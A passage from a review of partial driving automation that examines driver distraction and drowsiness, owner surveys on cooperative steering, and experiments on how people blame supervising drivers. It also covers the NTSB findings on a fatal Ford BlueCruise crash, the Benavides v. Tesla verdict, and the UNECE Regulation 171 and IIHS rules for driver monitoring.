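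Drowsiness is harder to judge from the existing recordings because coders cannot see the driver's eyes in the dark. Tesla reports a third as many fatigue events with Full Self-Driving as in manual driving. However, it acknowledges that its fleet data do not control for time of day, and people may use the system at different hours than they drive manually.

In June 2025, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* set out plans for a study that could address several of these problems. The study will use recordings of more than 230 drivers of Level 2 cars, each observed for up to 18 months. The researchers want to compare drowsiness and distraction with the automation on and off, and examine their role in crashes and near misses.

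They also plan to find out whether drivers switch the automation on because they are getting drowsy or intend to do something else. If so, the automation is not the only cause of the distraction recorded while it is on. But a tired driver who uses the system for relief would be replacing steering with supervision, which is harder to do well when drowsy and does less to keep them awake.

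## Surveys: what owners say and whom the public blames

Cameras can record what drivers do with their hands and eyes, but researchers have to ask them what they expect of the car and whom they would blame for a crash. One large survey asked owners whether they would steer along with the automation, and an experiment at Delft asked members of the public to judge a driver who had failed to take over in time.

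### Owners of four makes watch three videos

Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (*Design intent gets lost in translation*, 2024) surveyed 1,260 American car owners who used partial automation at least sometimes. The survey was conducted online for IIHS between August 2023 and March 2024. Tesla and General Motors owners numbered 316 each, Ford owners 314, and owners of a Nissan or an Infiniti, Nissan's luxury brand, 314. As a check, the researchers showed them a picture of a dashboard display and asked them to point out, for example, where it indicated that the car was helping to steer.

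Ford's and Nissan's systems had cooperative steering, and Tesla's and General Motors' did not. Each owner watched three videos of a car of their own make in the left lane of a motorway in Virginia, with the automation on:

- **Empty road.** Nothing happens for 20 seconds, and no other vehicle is nearby.
- **Uncomfortable.** The car overtakes a pickup truck that is towing a loaded trailer and driving on the line between the lanes.
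- **Hazardous.** The pickup and trailer swerve in and out of their lane several times, then settle on the line before the car passes.

After each video, owners said how they would steer and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

| | Tesla | General Motors | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would steer to one side, empty road | 11% | 16% | 22% | 22% |
| Would steer to one side, uncomfortable | 27% | 33% | 39% | 37% |
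| Would steer to one side, hazardous | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |
| No hands on the wheel, empty road | 7% | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| No hands on the wheel, uncomfortable | 8% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| No hands on the wheel, hazardous | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

Mueller and colleagues then compared owners of the two cooperative makes with owners of the other two. They adjusted the answers about steering for what people would do in the same situation without automation, and the answers about hands for how often people generally drove hands-free. Brackets below give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

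| Owners of cooperative systems were | Empty road | Uncomfortable | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely to steer to one side | 36% (3 to 77) | 26% (8 to 45) | 29% (12 to 46) |
| Less likely to have no hands on the wheel | 3% (from 34% less to 41% more likely) | 40% (9 to 61) | 48% (22 to 67) |

These percentages are differences in likelihood. The statistical model produced odds ratios, which look larger than differences in likelihood when an answer is common. Suppose 30 of 100 owners in one group and 45 of 100 in another would steer to one side. The second group is 1.5 times as likely to do so. But its odds are 45 to 55, against 30 to 70 in the first group, which gives an odds ratio of 1.91. Mueller and colleagues used this formula to convert odds ratios into relative likelihoods:

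Relative likelihood = OR / ((1 − P₀) + P₀ × OR)

OR is the odds ratio, and P₀ is the share of the comparison group that gave the answer. In the example, P₀ is 0.3 and the result is 1.91 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 1.91) = 1.5, which means the other group was 50 per cent more likely to give that answer.

A relative difference can also sound large when it involves few people. In the hazardous scenario, about 10 per cent of Tesla and General Motors owners would have had no hands on the wheel, compared with about 5 per cent of Ford and Nissan owners. The 48 per cent difference is between roughly 63 people in one group and 31 in the other.

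### Little difference on the empty road

The empty-road answers matter most for the problem of passivity because, without a hazard such as a weaving trailer, the reason to take hold of the wheel has to come from the car or the driver. On the empty road, cooperative steering made no reliable difference to whether owners said they would keep a hand on the wheel, although the confidence interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction.

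Owners of cooperative systems were more likely to say they would steer to one side of the empty road, but this is a weak sign of involvement. They had nothing to steer away from, and the researchers grouped people who would steer to stay in the middle with people who would not steer at all. Similar shares of each make's owners said they would not steer: 19 per cent for Tesla, 23 for General Motors, 18 for Ford and 21 for Nissan. Cooperative steering may therefore have affected where in the lane owners would drive rather than whether they would steer.

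Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that most of these systems are meant for straight roads, where drivers can go for long periods making only minor corrections, and they leave open how designers could encourage continuous steering there. Haptic shared control has the same problem. A 20-second video is also too short to cause boredom, so the answers reflect what alert people intend to do, not what they do after an hour.

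### Design, brand or habit?

Owners' stated intentions may be more cautious than their driving. Only 4 to 11 per cent of each group said they would have no hands on the wheel in the empty-road video. Yet in the same survey, 30 to 33 per cent said they drove with both hands off the wheel most or all of the time, including a third of the Nissan owners, whose system required hands on the wheel. When asked about a particular video, people may describe how they think they ought to drive.

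Every cooperative system in the survey was in a Ford or a Nissan, so any other difference between these makes and the other two, including who chooses to buy them, could explain the results. Without automation, 27 per cent of Ford owners and 29 per cent of Nissan owners would have steered to one side on the empty road, compared with 16 per cent of Tesla owners and 19 per cent of General Motors owners. The researchers adjusted for this difference in habits but could not adjust for everything that draws a person to a particular make.

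Alexandra Mueller told IIHS that drivers may be less willing to steer if their system switches off whenever they do, because "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again". Her explanation is plausible, especially for Tesla owners, who had to switch the system back on themselves. But it doesn't fit well with what owners believed. The researchers showed owners a car moving gently from one side of its lane to the other and asked how their own system would respond. Most owners of every make thought it would stay on, and only a small minority thought it would switch off completely.

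Mueller and colleagues conclude that the influence of cooperative steering is largely implicit. Drivers may have learned not to steer against a system that switches off when they do, without being able to describe what it does. The same pattern would appear if each make attracted different kinds of buyers.

This mistaken belief is dangerous because a Tesla owner who moves over for a lorry and thinks the car is still centering itself may relax their grip when the car is no longer steering. These answers suggest that systems that switch off often fail to prevent confusion about who is steering, although some designers defend them on that ground. Many owners also misunderstood when they had to keep their hands on the wheel. Among Tesla owners, 45 per cent thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, although their system required hands on the wheel. Among General Motors owners,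 whose system allowed hands-free driving on some roads, 59 per cent thought it was not designed for long hands-free periods.

The survey did not measure how hard each car's wheel resists the driver. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that some systems that stay on push back so strongly that drivers complain of the car "fighting" them. Some carmakers make the resistance start high and fall quickly as the driver keeps turning the wheel, which makes it easier to take over.

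Mueller and colleagues also write that their results support the idea that cooperation reinforces a driver's sense of responsibility. However, their questions concerned steering, hands, comfort and competence. An owner who keeps both hands on the wheel beside a weaving trailer may do so because they feel responsible or because they are frightened.

### Would owners accept a more active role?

Only 13 per cent of Tesla owners, 16 per cent of General Motors owners and 18 per cent each of Ford and Nissan owners said they preferred to be involved in steering. Between 66 and 76 per cent of each group preferred to let the system handle things on its own. A carmaker that made them steer continuously would take away much of what they like about the system.

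Drivers in general seem more willing to take part in the driving. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) describes a survey of more than 1,000 drivers, more of whom preferred hands-on lane centering to a hands-free version than the reverse. They also overwhelmingly preferred to start automated lane changes themselves, but Mercedes and other carmakers are moving towards lane changes that the car starts.

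Hands-on systems also had broader appeal. More than three-quarters of people who preferred hands-free lane centering would buy a car with either version. Fewer than half of those who preferred the hands-on version, or had no preference, would buy a car with the hands-free one.

The two surveys are compatible, because a driver can want to hold the wheel and decide when to change lanes but leave the continuous steering to the car. Owners in the later survey also liked how their system responded to their steering more if they thought the system stayed on or came back by itself. Drivers would therefore probably object little to designs that let them steer, and many might accept having to make an occasional decision. A system that stops helping unless the driver keeps steering would be much harder to sell.

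Owners who thought they steered better than their system were more likely to want to be involved. If systems improve, fewer owners will think they steer better, and fewer may want an active role.

Some owners would not steer or hold the wheel in any of the three videos. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these people might benefit from designs that require continuous participation, but they would probably also resent such designs most. The survey can't show how many would switch the system off, because it excluded people who rarely or never used theirs.

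### Blaming a driver who could not react in time

Beckers and colleagues tested whether people judging a driver after a crash take account of how automation affects the driver's ability. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online, excluded 12 who failed attention checks, and gave each person one of five versions of their crash story. In every version, the driver, Robyn, fails to take over after a sudden request, and the car crashes.

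Robyn's behaviour before the crash was different in each version. Robyn was paying full attention, looking for a podcast, wondering what to have for dinner, reading the news on the car's screen, or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants used scales from 0 to 100 to rate Robyn's awareness, Robyn's ability to take control successfully, and how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer were. Putting the published coefficients into the study's equations gives these approximate ratings for Robyn:

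| | Attentive | Distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation | 81 | 34 |
| Ability to take control | 75 | 41 |
| Responsibility for the crash | 73 | 86 |

Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less able to avoid the crash, but they held the distracted Robyn more responsible. This increase was only just significant, and it was much smaller than the gap between Robyn and the other parties. In the model, the car scored 65 points below Robyn and the manufacturer 56 points below.

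Participants' ratings of Robyn's ability were almost unrelated to how much they blamed Robyn. The slope was 0.07 and did not differ significantly from zero. At that slope, someone who rated Robyn's ability at 20 would assign about 4 points less responsibility than someone who rated it at 80. Blame also did not shift to the car or the manufacturer as Robyn's ability fell.

It also made no significant difference whether Robyn had chosen to do something else or had drifted into thought. *Attention all 'drivers'* reports a similar result from 205 people who read about a car hitting a pedestrian. Whether the driver was using a phone, sleeping, working or driving under the influence did not significantly change whom these readers blamed. People who read such stories may judge mainly by the driver's role and pay little attention to the details.

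In the study by Beckers and colleagues, many of the reasons participants gave concerned that role. Participants wrote that Robyn had chosen to use such a car, should have known what the manual required, and should have been supervising. Only a few mentioned human limits such as slow reactions, and these participants blamed Robyn less.

### The culpability gap

Beckers and colleagues call this mismatch a culpability gap: the driver receives most of the blame despite having had little chance to change the outcome, and others who contributed receive too little. They apply a principle from the human factors researcher Frank Flemisch and colleagues that people's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control what happens. The distracted Robyn is a clear example of the gap, with ratings of 41 for ability and 86 for responsibility.

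The two ratings are not directly comparable, because 41 points of ability are not equivalent to 41 points of responsibility. Beckers and colleagues offer the comparison only as a qualitative guide.

The principle is also open to dispute. People blame a drunk driver who can't brake in time for driving drunk rather than for having slow reflexes. By the same reasoning, Robyn is to blame for opening the news. Blaming Robyn for a daydream is harder to justify, since underload theories predict that many people's minds will wander when they supervise a reliable car. Blame is hardest to justify for the attentive Robyn, who did what the manual demanded and still received a rating of 73.

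People might judge real crashes differently. The participants had a median age of 25, and 201 of the 250 people recruited never or rarely drove partly automated cars. Nobody told them how automation affects attention, and Beckers and colleagues do not know whether this information would change their answers. The published wording of the longer daydream describes a lapse of "a few seconds", which may help explain why longer distractions did not significantly increase blame. The car always asked the driver to take over, so the experiment does not cover silent failures, after which people might judge the driver more leniently.

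### Blame for supervisors

Later research suggests that people are especially likely to blame someone who supervises a machine. In *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 988 people in the United Kingdom about failures in driving and air traffic control. Participants blamed the AI more than the human when it was only a tool or was fully in control. They blamed the human more only when the AI acted under human supervision. Mei and colleagues call this Level 3, but a person who must supervise and intervene is closer to a Level 2 driver.

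Awad and colleagues earlier found that people blamed the human more than the machine when both made mistakes. They presented their scenarios to 5,000 respondents, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*.

Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, found that people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because they thought the humans had less control. This is compatible with the results of Beckers and colleagues, who varied the driver's state at a single level of automation. People may find it easier to see that someone without pedals cannot brake than that someone with working pedals has lost track of the traffic.

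People still hold users responsible when a car is fully automated. Zhai, in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that they do so because they expect users to foresee the possible consequences, not because they think users have more control. The result held in both China and South Korea, whether or not the user was in the car.

Professionals can judge their own role in much the same way. In November 2026, *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* reported the views of 34 fire service personnel in Himeji, Japan. They imagined ambulances whose crews did not have to steer or use the pedals. Even so, 21 of them considered the crew on board most responsible for a crash in ordinary driving, and 19 said the same of a crash on an emergency run. One respondent would refuse to use the technology if drivers had to answer for crashes that happened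 while it was in control. The sample is small and comes from a single station, but the responses suggest that fear of blame could deter some people from using automation.

A car's design and marketing can also affect how people assign blame. Stewart and Gallegos (2025), in *What would I see in court?*, asked 403 Americans, as potential jurors, about self-driving cars that misread road signs or picked the wrong one. Respondents blamed the driver more when the car showed its reading of a sign in a head-up display than when it showed it on the console. In three of the four scenarios, more than half said they would blame the manufacturer more if its advertisements had promised that drivers did not need to concentrate on the road. A real jury assigned part of the blame to Tesla after a fatal crash in Florida, according to Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025).

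### Feeling responsible without being able to act

The head-up display result raises a serious objection to designing for felt responsibility. A clearer display, a reminder or a request for confirmation may make drivers feel more responsible and give other people more reason to blame them, without giving drivers more time to react. Suppose a car reminds its driver every ten minutes that they are in charge, then fails silently two seconds before a crash. A driver who needs three seconds to respond will crash with or without the reminders. The reminders may make the driver feel guiltier, and the car will have a record of warning them.

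In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) showed that people can feel responsible for an outcome they could not have prevented. Their 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. A simulated AI let them choose from six, four, two or one of the possible actions. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

Afterwards, participants who had been limited to one action felt less responsible than those who had two, four or six options, with no significant difference among the latter groups. Nobody could have saved the drone in the last situation, so having a choice seems to have made people feel more responsible without helping them prevent the crash. Part of the difference may come from the earlier situations, when participants with more than one option made more mistakes. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer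 pseudo-choices, much like the simulator lever that started a manoeuvre the researchers had already chosen.

Making drivers feel more responsible would not automatically widen the culpability gap, which concerns the blame that other people assign. But drivers who feel more responsible could be more willing to accept blame that manufacturers ought to share. George and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that drivers who make only subtle corrections feel less responsible while outsiders wrongly blame them for crashes. They call for objective measures for assigning responsibility. It is unfair to blame drivers who had no real chance to avoid a crash, whether or not they expect the blame.

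The best reply to the objection is that readiness is part of ability. A driver who feels responsible may watch the road and hold the wheel, and so need less time to respond. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which drivers steered sooner and made smaller corrections when their hands were already on the wheel. In the silent-failure example, a driver whose response time fell from three seconds to one and a half might avoid the crash. Ability would then depend partly on the design, and raising felt responsibility could narrow the gap.

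This reply works only if being involved improves the driver's response. The AstaZero experiments suggest that steering prepares drivers better than just resting their hands on the wheel.

Reminders that leave the driver idle are therefore the most likely to make drivers feel more to blame for a crash without making them better able to prevent one. To find out whether a design does this, researchers would need to measure both how responsible drivers feel and how well the same drivers respond when the automation fails. The design has this effect if the ratings of responsibility rise but the responses don't improve.

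## Crash cases and the rules for driver engagement

One night in February 2024, a driver using Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, received two reminders to look at the road, 21 seconds apart. Eight seconds after the second, the car hit a stationary Honda at 120 km/h, killing the Honda's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructs the crash from the car's records in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

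### An "attentive" driver in San Antonio

The driver was following navigation directions to a charging station. The road was straight, dry and lit, and a witness described the traffic as sparse, so the driving was undemanding until the Honda came into view. The Honda was stopped in the middle lane, and its driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes impairment. Shortly before, a woman in a Chevrolet without cruise control had come up behind the Honda and changed lanes in time.

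The Ford neither braked nor steered away. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles above 65 mph (105 km/h), because the system might mistake a sign or bridge for a car and brake for no reason. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was on but did not activate. The driver recalled no alerts, and the module that would have recorded a collision warning saved no data about the crash.

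| Time before impact | What the car recorded |
|---|---|
| 29 seconds | A chime and a message telling the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | The same alert again |
| Last 5 seconds | Looks of 1 to 1.6 seconds at the centre screen, and three glances at the road totalling at most 0.4 seconds |
| 2 seconds | An image of the driver facing forward, with one eye apparently closed and the other partly open |

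Throughout the last five seconds, the monitoring system classed the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It classed drivers as distracted only after they had looked away continuously for more than five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In principle, a driver could keep looking away for 4.8 seconds and glancing back for 0.2, and so spend 96 per cent of the time looking away without ever receiving an alert.

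BlueCruise had cooperative steering, but this does nothing for a driver who isn't steering.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond, which it attributed to distraction and overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, as contributing factors. These findings do not divide legal liability.

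NTSB also named Ford's design as a contributing factor in a second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia eight days later, because the system let an impaired driver travel about 27 mph over the limit through roadworks. Prosecutors charged that driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date when Newsday reported on it in March 2026. Ford responded that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ. That is compatible with NTSB's criticism, since the monitor in San Antonio worked as Ford had designed it to.

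### How a jury divided responsibility in Florida

In the Benavides case, a court divided responsibility between a driver and a carmaker. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

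In August 2025, jurors found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash, leaving most of the responsibility with McGee (Claims Journal, 2026). The jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, but $200 million of this was punitive damages, which punish a company's conduct rather than measure its share in causing a crash. The size of the award is therefore weak evidence of how jurors compared Tesla with McGee.

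Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million* reports that Tesla's lawyers accused the plaintiffs of blaming the car even though McGee had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer argued that the name Autopilot itself misled people. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge's pretrial opinion mentioned a 2016 Tesla video with the message that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons".

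McGee knew that he had taken his eyes off the road, and drivers know without a monitoring camera that this is dangerous. But a company that encourages people to think of the driver as a formality makes such behaviour more likely, and can foresee it. Under the verdict, these were separate contributions to the same crash, so a driver's acceptance of responsibility does not clear the manufacturer.

Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The legal advocacy group WLF argues in a brief that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punitive damages (WLF, *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc*, 2026). A coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce objects to making carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the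 U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

The coalition's objection matters beyond this case. Carmakers that only have to match their competitors have no legal reason to be the first to improve their safeguards, but if juries can require more, carmakers learn what the law required only after someone has died.

### What these cases can and cannot show

The San Antonio records show that a driver can satisfy a monitoring camera with brief glances and still miss a stationary car. They cannot show how often this happens, because nobody counted the trips on which drivers glanced in the same way and arrived safely. The Chevrolet driver's escape does not prove that manual driving is safer, since many people crash while driving manually.

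Even the number of crashes is uncertain. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's online forum post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from investigators. The NTSB concludes that federal data on such crashes are probably incomplete. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported three further deadly crashes in federal filings and questioned how much the public can learn from records so heavily redacted.

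Investigators also cannot establish how responsible a driver felt. According to Ford's notes, the San Antonio driver said he "was definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed this, since he kept glancing up, or he may have been protecting himself after a death. McGee also accepted responsibility only after the crash, which is weak evidence of what he thought while reaching for the phone.

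Both crashes involved drivers who did too little. Neither involved a driver struggling against the wheel, so they offer no evidence about steering conflict.

### A limit on force but not on conflict

International rules limit the force a driver needs to override the car's steering. A 2018 UNECE amendment to Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, sets the limit at 50 newtons for emergency steering functions. Regulation 171 applies the same limit to partial automation and gives the driver's steering priority over the system's.

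Fifty newtons is about the weight of five kilograms, and at the rim of a wheel with a radius of 20 centimetres it produces a torque of 10 newton metres. In the cyclist example, Zwaan and colleagues' strong controller took only about 5 newtons at the rim, so a car could push back ten times as hard and still comply with the 50-newton limit.

There are reasons to allow this much force. If a slight touch could override emergency steering, a startled driver could cancel a swerve that was about to save a pedestrian. In everyday lane centering, an accidental nudge could interrupt the support if the threshold were very low. But while the limit ensures that drivers can override the steering, it doesn't ensure that they rarely have to fight it. It also sets no maximum duration, so a car that made its driver hold 40 newtons for a minute would meet it.

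Regulation 171 also limits abrupt sideways movements and requires that the driver can control whatever the system does, allowing for reaction time. Cooperative steering is optional. The system may stay on while the driver steers, for example around a pothole, but a system that switches off can also be approved.

### When a car must warn its driver

The rules against passivity are much more detailed. Under the original text of Regulation 171, a car travelling above 10 km/h must prompt the driver to hold the wheel once their hands have been off it for 5 seconds. The prompt may come up to 5 seconds later if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the driver does not respond, the car must add a sound or vibration within another 10 seconds.

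The limits for drivers who look away are stricter. The table compares the latest times that UNECE allows with those required for a "good" rating in IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024). All times are measured from when the driver looks away.

| Step | Regulation 171, original text | IIHS "good" rating |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 seconds | 10 seconds, in two forms such as sound and light |
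| Stronger warning | 8 seconds | 20 seconds, by a third form of alert or by slowing down |
| Instruction to take control | 13 seconds | Not required |
| Car begins to slow or stop | 18 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Lockout for the rest of the drive | After more than one emergency response | After one emergency slowdown |

The San Antonio driver would not have triggered the 5-second warning in the last moments before the crash, because he never looked away for that long at once. Regulation 171 allows a car to treat a driver as attentive again after he looks back for 0.2 seconds, the same period that Ford used. However, it requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances away, for instance by making the driver watch the road for longer before the count restarts. This addresses the weakness that NTSB found, but the manufacturer decides how many glances are too many.

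Another provision covers uneventful driving. If the driver has given no input for a long time, the car must have a way to assess whether they are disengaged, such as checking for drowsiness, and must respond if they are. UNECE does not specify the length of time or the response. A carmaker could therefore comply by issuing another alert, without giving the driver anything to do.

### More freedom for the car, closer watching of the driver

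UNECE adopted a second series of amendments to Regulation 171 in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). UN vehicle rules take effect only after a six-month period for objections (European Commission, 2025). Amendments from the March session were provisionally due to start on 2 October. On a similar timetable, the June amendments would start in about January 2027, so they had probably not taken effect by early December 2026.

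GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists the main changes. Systems may start manoeuvres on their own on roads other than motorways and during hands-free driving. Monitoring and warnings become stricter, and manufacturers must report serious crashes to the authorities. The summary lists no change to the 50-newton limit. A separate proposal from April 2026 would let cars approved under the first series of amendments omit requests to hold the wheel when travelling at up to 130 km/h on roads that resemble motorways.

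Delegates disagreed about this direction. Norway welcomed the better monitoring but warned that hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car could bring assistance too close to full automation. China asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough to extend. The head of the working group replied that each version adds new uses and is not meant to fix safety problems in the previous one.

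Norway's concern is reasonable because the amendments leave the driver with fewer decisions to make, and a camera cannot replace the involvement that comes from making them.

### Ratings and recommendations in the United States

American regulators do less before a car goes on sale. NTSB's March 2026 report describes a lack of federal guidance for partial automation and an urgent need for performance standards for driver monitoring. NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) require effective monitoring and crash recording, and that the Department of Transportation issue guidelines for designing systems that promote driver engagement. It also asked Ford to detect short distractions that accumulate over time. NTSB cannot enforce these recommendations.

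The IIHS ratings partly fill this gap, although carmakers are free to ignore them. Test drivers cover the camera, look down while facing forward, and hold a foam block the size of a phone. The last test applies even to hands-free systems, because a driver whose hands are full is not ready to steer. In the first results, IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024).

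IIHS also penalizes systems that change lanes without the driver's involvement or stop centering the car when the driver steers. But these faults add few penalty points. A total of 0 to 9 earns a good rating, and 10 to 29 an acceptable one.

| Only fault | Penalty points | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Car changes lanes by itself | 5 | Good |
| Steering support switches off when the driver steers and needs manual reactivation | 10 | Acceptable |
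| Both of these | 15 | Acceptable |
| Poor attention reminders | 30 | Marginal |

IIHS rated Ford's Mustang Mach-E, the model in the San Antonio crash, poor overall, but the car met all the requirements for attention reminders. The IIHS test driver looks down continuously, so the test does not cover a driver who keeps glancing up, as the San Antonio driver did. A carmaker could therefore meet every reminder requirement without closing the loophole that NTSB criticised.

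### Heavy use of Tesla's supervised system

Everyday use of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can move far from the legal description of the driver's role. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (August 2026) described a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco who estimated that he relied on Tesla's driver assistance about 95 per cent of the time. His Uber score, which covers braking and acceleration, had risen from 70 to 98 per cent. One enthusiastic driver's estimate doesn't show how typical such use is, and a smooth ride is weak evidence of how well he supervises the system.

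The driver is still legally responsible for the car throughout the journey and may not text while the software drives. He can choose how assertively the car drives, from "sloth" to "Mad Max", but this gives him no continuing task. A cabin camera checks whether he is watching the road.

The driver's duty to supervise is hardest to reconcile with the marketing when the driver has trouble driving. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, describes a Tesla video of a 93-year-old woman who uses the system to visit her family and run errands. Tesla's instructions require an attentive driver. Lawyers told Osmonbekov that people with slow reactions or poor eyesight would benefit most from a car that drives itself but may be least able to supervise one. Age alone does not make someone a poor supervisor, but the system cannot make up for failing eyesight if its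 safety depends on the driver seeing what it has missed.

NHTSA is also investigating Teslas that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road with the system on. It initially identified six crashes at red lights. Investigators will look at whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond, so the investigation concerns drivers' ability to respond as well as their duty to do so.

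### Testing the car's reminders

Neither Regulation 171 nor the IIHS ratings include a test of whether drivers feel responsible. They cover hands, head position, gaze and timing, and most of their time limits apply to the car. An IIHS engineer who pretends to be distracted can measure how soon the warning comes, but not how an owner would respond if the system failed without warning after an hour on an empty motorway.

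The rules on information in Regulation 171 come closest to addressing drivers' sense of responsibility. The car's messages must encourage drivers to understand their tasks and responsibilities, and manufacturers must provide free material reminding them of both. UNECE admits that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that anyone reads or understands this material. At AstaZero, drivers who had received such explanations still waited for the car to avoid the obstacle.

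Regulators have good reasons not to make approval depend on how responsible drivers feel. Questionnaire answers would be easy to influence, for instance with stern reminders. Behaviour is a better basis for a rule, but what matters is whether ordinary drivers notice a hazard the car has missed and act in time. The San Antonio driver passed his car's attention test during the five seconds when he needed to notice the hazard and act.
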